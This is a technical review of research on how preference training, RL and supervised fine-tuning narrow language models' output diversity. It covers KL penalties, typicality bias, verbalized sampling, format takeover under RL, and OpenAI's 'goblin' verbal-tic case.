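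Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference model often gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since each added token lowers a text's probability. This makes the finding weaker evidence about opinions, because two long texts can express the same view yet differ enormously in probability, and a view's total probability is spread over a huge number of possible wordings.

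Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(y), which makes the ideal probabilities proportional to exp(r) and so matches the raters' split. The bonus would also encourage nonsense if it applied to every possible text, so they use it only for answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. At β = 1, this cut a measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. However, in the Llama-2-7B run with the lowest mismatch at β = 0.1, answers averaged 256 tokens, against 131 with the ordinary penalty, and their perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, rose from 5.5 to 6.2.

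Slocum and colleagues place more of the blame on small values of β. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference model gives equally often, then at β = 0.1 the ideal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. They split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety, with weight α, and one that keeps answers plausible to the reference model, with weight β. The ideal solution becomes

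π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Ordinary training is the case α = β. Raising α while holding β fixed weakens the effect of the raters' preferences, and at α = 1 the model reproduces their proportions, apart from the influence of the reference model. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, intermediate values of α worked best because quality dropped at high values.

Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's, preserved several styles of solution, while the usual penalty left only one. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's skew survives under a wide family of alternative penalties, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that even the ideal solution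 is concentrated under either version of KL when the penalty is weak. These claims are compatible, because a different penalty may preserve more variety in a given run even though none of these penalties makes a small β harmless.

It is also not obvious that a model should reproduce its raters' split. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority preference can remove mistakes, as taking a vote can. The case for exaggerating it is much weaker in matters of taste. If raters choose one of two synonyms 55% of the time, and the reference model uses both equally, the ideal model uses the favourite 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01.

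## The preference for typical text and the narrowing of outputs

Raters may pick one of two equally good answers just because its wording is more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few of the answers it could give. They draw on psychology experiments which found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

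They split the reward for an answer y into two parts:

r(y) = quality(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that a base model assigns to the answer y, used as a measure of how typical the answer is. The weight α is how much raters reward typical text in addition to rewarding its quality.

### Measuring the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues compared answers that were equally correct. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, then tested whether the difference within a pair predicted which answer raters had found more helpful.

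The estimated effect of typicality, α, was 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival won roughly 59% of comparisons.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict, and the regression had no term for length. Some of α may therefore be a reward for quality.

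A second test covered four preference datasets and five base models. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the test didn't control for quality at all, and GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers in one of the datasets.

### From a small lean to a power

Putting this reward into the reweighting formula for preference training gives

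π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp([quality(y) + α log π_ref(y)] / β)

Since exp((α/β) × log π_ref(y)) is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, this becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so it cancels. Each answer's probability under the trained model is then proportional to its reference probability raised to the power 1 + α/β.

Suppose the reference model gives four equally good answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. The cubes are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1. The trained model therefore gives these answers 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% of the time, although they are equally good.

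Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power of 3 has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third, except that training has built the change into the model. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but an answer that starts at 4%, with 192 others at 0.5% each, rises to 73%.

The estimated α can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the power is then about 1.06, not 6.7.

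The bias can still have a large effect, because long answers differ greatly in total probability. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raises the reward by about 0.35. If 2% of the reference model's answers share a habit, and all of them are one standard deviation more typical than the rest, the habit appears in about 40% of the ideal solution's answers at β = 0.1.

### Asking for several answers at once

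Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. Their proof assumes that the model has collapsed completely and can estimate the original probabilities well.

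They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, drawing 30 responses per prompt. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity between pairs of embeddings.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
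|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but a judge model scored the quality about one point lower for poems and jokes and about three points lower for stories.

Asking for a list without probabilities achieved between 59% and 89% of the improvement, depending on the task. For stories, human raters saw a clearer benefit from adding the probabilities. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, they gave 2.74 to stories requested one at a time, 2.76 to those from a plain list and 3.06 to those from verbalized sampling.

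*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% with the plain request and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities helped slightly.

Either way, the rarer answers are still available in the trained model. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, it answered "California" 95 times. With verbalized sampling, it answered "California" 5 times and named 20 different states. They also measured how often each state appeared as an answer in a large collection of web text. The probabilities that GPT-4.1 wrote down matched those frequencies much better than the frequencies of its single answers did. However, naming states is a very simple test,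 and the web text is only a proxy for GPT-4.1's undisclosed training data.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) examined this gap in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Most of their tests used GPT-4o at temperature 1, with 200 separate calls for each condition. When they asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

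Stating the desired probabilities in the prompt didn't make GPT-4o's answers match them. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it always answered A, and when the percentages were swapped, it always answered B. Yet when asked to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

Jang and colleagues measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and desired probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match. Across five tasks, separate calls had an average error of 0.52, and none of seven changes to the prompt, including step-by-step reasoning, brought it below 0.43. Descriptions of the distribution had an error of 0.03, but they were an easier test because the model only had to repeat the distribution stated in the prompt.

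Researchers sometimes simulate a survey by asking a model to answer as many different people and then adding up the answers. In a test on 100 opinion survey questions, this method had an error of 0.46 against the real survey results, using 100 invented respondents per question. Asking GPT-4o once for the population's distribution of answers reduced the error to 0.22. The model therefore had fairly good information about the variety of opinion, but its individual answers didn't show it.

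A higher temperature can't realistically fix the individual answers. On some tasks, the log-probabilities of the two most likely options differed by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70 to 30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

The problem gets worse after pretraining. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. They also scaled up and down the weight difference between a base model and its tuned version. Larger shares of the update produced larger errors, which is good evidence that the update causes the increase.

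Typicality bias in preference data can't be the whole cause, because the effect also appears in Mistral, which its developers describe as having had SFT but no RLHF. In the OLMo 2 models, the error grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL.

### Where in training the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through three lines of training from the same base model:

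- The Think line goes through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, followed by DPO and RL.
- The Instruct line goes through the same three stages, but its SFT answers come from more sources and leave out the written reasoning.
- The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO, and applies RL directly to the base model.

They used 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested opinions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. After removing any written reasoning, they measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of answers. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

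| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct line's SFT starts from the Think model after that model's own SFT. Its 38% loss of variety therefore combines a 62% loss from the Think SFT with a recovery of 24 percentage points from the Instruct SFT. SFT first narrowed the model and then widened it, which suggests that the data matter at least as much as the method. DPO probably caused only a small loss in the Think line because little variety was left to remove.

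Karouzos and colleagues compare each model with the base model, not with the data it was fine-tuned on. If two similar teacher models wrote nearly all of that data, a model that copies it faithfully will still be less varied than the base model. The large drop in variety at SFT may therefore not be amplification.

Other studies find the main loss of variety at a different stage of training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that diversity in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO when the prompt asked for one answer. Verbalized sampling kept it at about 15%. By contrast, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found that stories by two 7-billion-parameter model families became more predictable to an outside model, and that almost all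 of this change happened during SFT. Such differences would be expected if the narrowing depends on the data used at each stage.

The sampling settings also affect the size of the losses. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p 0.95 limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A low temperature narrows an already uneven distribution more than a balanced one. Suppose training changes the split between two answers from 70–30 to 90–10. The chance that two samples differ then falls by 57% at temperature 1 and by 85% at temperature 0.6.

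Semantic diversity measures differences in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, it fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in the Think line, while a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A check for repeated phrases could therefore miss the narrowing in meaning.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without written reasoning, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks but barely changed diversity. They conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss of diversity alone. That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because they tested only one such change. Another, asking for several answers at once, recovers a good deal of variety.

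### When less variety means better answers

Some of the lost variety was only a variety of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues take up an argument by Lake, Choi and Durrett that much of the apparent collapse is quality control, and test it on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated the diversity of all 16 answers, Dₐ, and the diversity of the correct ones alone, D_c. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

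(D_c before − D_c after) / (Dₐ before − Dₐ after)

As an invented example, suppose Dₐ falls from 0.30 to 0.12 and D_c from 0.20 to 0.11. The total loss is 0.18 and the loss among correct answers is 0.09, so half of the total is real narrowing and the other half comes from removing errors.

Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss of diversity on instructions with checkable formats and 57% to 64% on mathematics. It made up 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The lowest figure may be too low, because the Think model's correct solutions to that second set were very similar in structure by a separate measure.

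Removing errors also helps explain why RL-Zero scores so well in the diversity table. Its models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, close to the base model's 56%, while the final Think model solved 93%. The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because training had improved them much less.

Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect ones. By one measure, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, while the final Think and Instruct models' stories amounted to about 2.6. Yet a model used as a judge picked the trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. This supports the quality argument here too, but comparing single stories can't detect repetition, because a model could win every comparison with the same well-written story.

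A judge that favours typical text would also overrate models with narrow outputs. To test whether training strengthens this bias, Nik Khah and Bahreini had models from each stage of training choose the better of two short stories. No trained model's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories. The study used only ten prompts and two model families, and it had no human raters, so it did not test typicality bias in people.

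### Narrow defaults

A narrow default may be acceptable if users can easily ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can still do so after one-sided training. Their questions concerned everyday decisions and had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

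The models trained by SFT chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. Every training example favoured that side, so the high rate was expected and isn't amplification. But the preference also spread to questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of training, and to answers the models wrote in their own words.

The researchers then told the models which side to take. At first, the models could follow instructions for either side. With more training or a weaker KL penalty, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. They stopped following instructions to take the opposing side later in free-form answers than when picking an option, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

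In most of the failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only to identify the matching answer. This restored much of their ability to follow either instruction and left their default answers mostly unchanged, so a developer may be able to keep a strong default without losing the alternatives.

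## Why reinforcement learning settles on one of several successful patterns

RL can make a minority pattern the usual one even when no rater has judged it. When developers train a model on mathematics or code, an automatic check typically gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a model solves problems in two formats, using the first 30% of the time and the second 70%. It gets 60% of problems right in the first format and 40% in the second. In each round of training, its developers keep only the correct answers and train the model to imitate them.

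Of every 100 answers in the first round, 18 are correct answers in the first format and 28 are correct answers in the second. The first format therefore makes up 39% of the retraining data, and a model that copies this data exactly will use that format 39% of the time. Each round multiplies the first format's odds by 60/40, or 1.5.

| Rounds completed | Share of answers in the first format | Answers that are correct |
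|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 46% |
| 1 | 39% | 48% |
| 2 | 49% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 52% |
| 5 | 76% | 55% |
| 10 | 96% | 59% |

The model never uses a format more often than it appears in the latest training data. The increase comes from discarding wrong answers between rounds. An auditor who counted formats in one round's data would therefore correctly predict the next model's formats but miss the continuing increase over later rounds.

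The example is close to a standard RL algorithm. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies policy gradient, the method behind PPO, in a small model that finds routes through a network. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, and no KL penalty, the loss at each step equals the SFT loss on the correct answers the model has just produced. One RL step changes a model much less than a full round of retraining, but it selects answers in the same way.

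The example also assumes that the success rates stay at 60% and 40%. If the model could learn to give only the answers that its developers kept, it would be right every time after one round. Both formats would then succeed equally often, and the first format's share would stay at 39%. The first format takes over only because the model can change its format more easily than it can stop making mistakes within one.

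### Formats with a known origin

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so outsiders usually can't tell how common a format was before RL. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore pretrained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Nearly all their mixtures contained general mathematical text and one or more of three public sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format:

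- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, each solved by a short Python function that always has the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, solved with code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, solved in ordinary prose.

They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. One format came to dominate the models' outputs in run after run.

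| Model | Solved problems in pretraining | Before RL | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | Mixed formats | Python function |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times over | 28% Python function, 62% tagged code | Python function |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 eight times over | Similar to the row above | Tagged code |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times over | Mixed formats | Tagged code |
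| 1 billion | All three sets | Prose had the lowest share | Prose |

In the second row, the format at 28% displaced the one at 62% within one pass through the training questions. Accuracy typically rose most while one format was taking over, and in most runs the format that took over was the one that had been most accurate before RL. These particular findings agree with the invented example.

In two of the runs, the model settled on a format that was less accurate than Python at the start. In the first, doubling the amount of tagged code in pretraining barely changed the smaller model's starting share of each format, yet tagged code took over. The model ended up less accurate than in the run where Python won, and it got worse near the end of training. Measuring each format's share and accuracy just before RL would have led to the wrong prediction. In the second, the 1-billion-parameter model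 settled on prose, which was its rarest format at the start.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in prose, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, the outcome depends partly on how much a format's success rate can improve during training, whereas the invented example keeps that rate fixed. They don't explain why the extra tagged code reversed the result.

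A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety. With a penalty weight β of 0.001, the smaller model trained on all three sets answered almost entirely with Python functions. At 0.01, it still gave some prose answers, and its final accuracy was about the same. Removing the penalty had much the same effect as setting β to 0.001.

The researchers also measured pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. It fell slightly by the end of training at β = 0.001 and held steady at 0.01. So a model can become more accurate on its first attempt while solving fewer problems when given many attempts.

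RL also made the answers more uniform within a format. During RL, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM increasingly copied the question into a note at the top of the function, left out other comments, and settled on one kind of quotation mark around the note. The choice of quotation mark doesn't affect what the code computes, so a habit can spread without earning any reward itself, perhaps because it happened to accompany successful answers.

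The choice of algorithm mattered too. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average, also led to a single format, but less smoothly. In the model with three formats, the Python function took over even at β = 0.01. Zhao and colleagues then tried expert iteration, the method most like the invented example. For up to three rounds, they sampled 64 answers per problem and fine-tuned on the distinct correct ones. The mix of formats shifted only mildly. The researchers think this is because they restarted from the original pretrained model in every round, so earlier shifts didn't build up in its weights. Removing duplicate answers may also have helped, since it reduces the influence of whatever the model repeats most.

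### Forward and reverse KL

The KL penalty is an obvious possible cause, because its usual form, reverse KL, penalises lost variety only lightly. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's answers, whereas forward KL is the average of log[π_ref(y)/π(y)] over the reference model's answers.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the trained model drops one of them. Reverse KL is then only log 2, or 0.69. Forward KL is infinite, because the reference model still gives an answer that the trained model never gives.

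Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a peak in a distribution. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to attribute the loss of variety under GRPO to reverse KL.

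*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues (2025), argues that this explanation is incomplete. A bell curve can only approximate a two-peaked target because it has one peak, but a flexible enough model can match the target exactly, and both kinds of KL are then zero. It matters more whether the target, meaning the best possible solution to the RL objective, gives all the good answers a high probability.

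With a reverse KL penalty, the best solution is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), as in preference training. With a forward KL penalty, it is

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and set β to 0.001. Under reverse KL, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Under forward KL, it gets 99.5% and the other answer keeps 0.5%. Forward KL is far gentler here, but at this weight nearly every output is still the same answer.

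If two answers have the same reward, the ideal solution under either penalty keeps their ratio from the reference model. A model that gives two correct answers in a ratio of 95 to 5 should still do so after training, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want every good answer to be common, but it isn't amplification, since the ratio hasn't changed.

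When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. Two answers end up equally likely when

r₂ − r₁ = β × [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

In one of the paper's examples, the first answer has a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1, but the first is about 6.7 times as likely in the reference model. The two answers become equally likely at β = 0.132, and the second becomes more common only when β is smaller than that.

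### Rescaling the reward

This equation also suggests a remedy, which GX-Chen and colleagues call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks out the answers whose reward is above a threshold and takes the one most likely under the reference model, z, as an anchor. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The rarer a good answer is in the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the 95-to-5 case, the rarer answer gets a bonus of β × log 19. Under reverse KL, this multiplies its probability relative to the common answer by 19, which makes the two equally likely.

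The first test of MARA used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to output either 1 or 2 in a set format and received the same reward for either. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the original model produced more often. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers almost equally often.

The gains were smaller on open-ended writing. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14 with MARA and reverse KL, and to 4.62 with MARA and forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25. On average, the answers didn't differ more in meaning than they did with GRPO. In a drug-design test, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but they didn't cover a clearly wider range of structures.

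Li and colleagues propose a different remedy. For each group of sampled answers, they give each answer a target share that grows with its reward, then penalise the squared difference between these targets and the shares implied by the model's probabilities. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, solution quality rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%. Because the targets ignore the reference model and give equally good answers equal shares, the method also changes the distribution the model is trained to match, much as MARA does. The improvement therefore doesn't show that reverse KL caused the collapse.

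### What a limited model can represent

The ideal solution would preserve the balance between equally rewarded answers, but real training runs often destroy it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces part of this difference to what a model can represent.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no penalty, any model that is always correct gets a perfect score, whether it repeats one answer or gives thousands of different ones. A KL penalty breaks this tie. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in their original proportions. In the two-format example, the filtered model uses the first format 39% of the time.

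A real model may not be able to match the filtered model, because it writes one token at a time and would have to predict which beginnings lead to correct endings. Suppose the model in the two-format example can only change how often it uses each format, while its success rate in each format stays fixed. The formats' average rewards differ by 0.2, so the best odds for the first format are (0.3/0.7) × exp(0.2/β).

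| β | Best share of the first format if the model can learn any distribution | Best share if it can change only its choice of format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 39% | over 99.99% |

The reward and penalty are the same in both columns. The less able model ends up using one format because switching format is the only way it can be right more often.

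Dymetman demonstrates the same effect with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. Each symbol the model generates depends only on the one before it, so the model can't directly match the last symbol to the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can generate by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half of its probability to the six correct sequences with a different middle symbol, which the trained model rarely generates.

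The same limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only by producing more wrong answers. Dymetman describes the extension to large language models as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

### How training favours the common answer

Giving the model enough capacity doesn't solve the problem either. When Dymetman let the model look at both earlier symbols, it could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed under ordinary training with a small β. The outcome can therefore depend as much on the steps training takes as on the solution it is meant to reach.

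Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse these steps for a model that stores one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities. An answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the model's current average reward. If training raises the average reward in very small steps, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers changes at the rate

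d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Two correct answers get the same reward and so have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger p, so its lead grows. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another 10%, and a single wrong answer 40%. The advantage of both correct answers is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so p times the advantage is 0.20 for the first and 0.04 for the second. Solving the equations shows that by the time 99% of answers are correct, the ratio between the two correct answers has grown from 5:1 to about 33:1.

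Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable regardless of the exploration strategy or regularisation. That is too strong when there is a KL penalty, which adds a term to the equation that pulls the ratio back towards its value in the reference model. The formula also gives each answer a separate score, whereas training a language model on one answer changes the probability of many others.

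One remedy is to divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group, which cancels the advantage of being common. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region, but with the correction it covered all four. The method requires a way to decide which answers count as the same, since two long texts are almost never identical.

Chance also reduces variety. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that an ideal RL step with 0/1 rewards multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. A real step uses a limited sample, so the proportions can shift by chance. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers half the time each, and each round retrains it to match 100 of its own answers. One round might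 produce 53 of one and 47 of the other, and the next round would start from that split. The split is as likely to move one way as the other, but an answer that disappears can't return. After 100 rounds, the chance that two sampled answers differ falls on average from 50% to about 18%.

Huang and colleagues confirmed this with an experiment in which every answer received a reward of −1. This reward makes the model's most frequent answers less likely, which should increase variety. Variety sometimes rose, but it fell over the long run, as their theory predicts.

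Wang and colleagues found that the route-finding model's answers kept getting less varied even after it solved every training problem. The same drift may explain this. Once every answer earns a reward of 1, policy gradient in this form amounts to retraining the model on its own samples. GRPO would stop updating the model at that point, because no answer in a group of correct answers scores above the average.

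### Rewards that ignore correctness

If training can favour common patterns even when the reward doesn't favour them, a meaningless reward might still change a model's habits. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several flawed rewards, including one assigned at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. The share of answers in which the model wrote code in its reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%, even with flawed rewards. Answers with code were already more accurate than the others before this training, so producing more of them raised overall accuracy. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

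A random reward favours no answer on average, so Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In their account, the limit restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so the model drifts towards what it already does most often.

Later work has challenged the gains in accuracy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5 could often complete the text of MATH-500 problems from the first part alone, which suggests that it had seen them in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably helped. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argued that several papers, including the one that reported these gains, had understated how accurate the models were before RL.

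Neither criticism accounts for the increase in answers with code, which is the more relevant result for amplification. But that result comes from one family of models whose pretraining data is not public, so nobody can compare the 65% with the rate in that data.

### A model that kept its variety

These results seem to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3 kept 93% of its base model's diversity when RL was the only further training. There are several ways both could be true.

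Zhao and colleagues counted answers in particular formats on the kind of problem they had trained on, while the other study's 93% is an average of differences in meaning over many tasks. A stock phrase could go from 2% to 60% of answers and hardly affect that average.

The smaller models also had more diversity for RL to remove, because Zhao and colleagues had deliberately given most of them competing formats. If a base model already writes 98% of its solutions in one format, RL can eliminate the other formats without reducing overall diversity much. Karouzos and colleagues did not report how many competing formats OLMo 3 had before RL.

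OLMo also kept its variety partly because RL alone barely raised its accuracy. Huang and colleagues show how higher accuracy reduces variety by splitting a model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its answers are, into parts:

entropy = (accuracy × entropy of correct answers) + (error rate × entropy of wrong answers) + a small term

The small term is at most 0.69. In the experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the entropy is 10 for correct answers and 30 for wrong ones. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% then lowers the total entropy from about 20 to about 12, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

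Huang and colleagues used this split to design a penalty that applies only to changes in the balance among correct answers. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, the new penalty preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty while allowing higher accuracy. For OLMo, counting each format before and after RL would show whether the model avoided the takeover or whether the average hid it.

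## When a model's outputs return to its training data

Preference training and RL can make a habit common in one model. If developers then use that model's answers as training examples, the habit enters the dataset and the next model starts out showing it more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and suggests that this kind of loop reinforced the habit.

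### The goblin habit

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, when staff were checking GPT-5.1's answers for verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since GPT-5.1 came out and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

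A bigger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second analysis. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, gave the model standing instructions (a system prompt) to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without that personality. The system prompt itself explains part of this difference.

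Staff then compared the model's RL answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". Training can magnify this kind of reward gap.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The two rates may still have been very different. For example, mentions could have tripled from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

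According to OpenAI, the reward favoured a playful style, and some rewarded answers happened to mention creatures. The model then mentioned creatures more often, and some of its answers became supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

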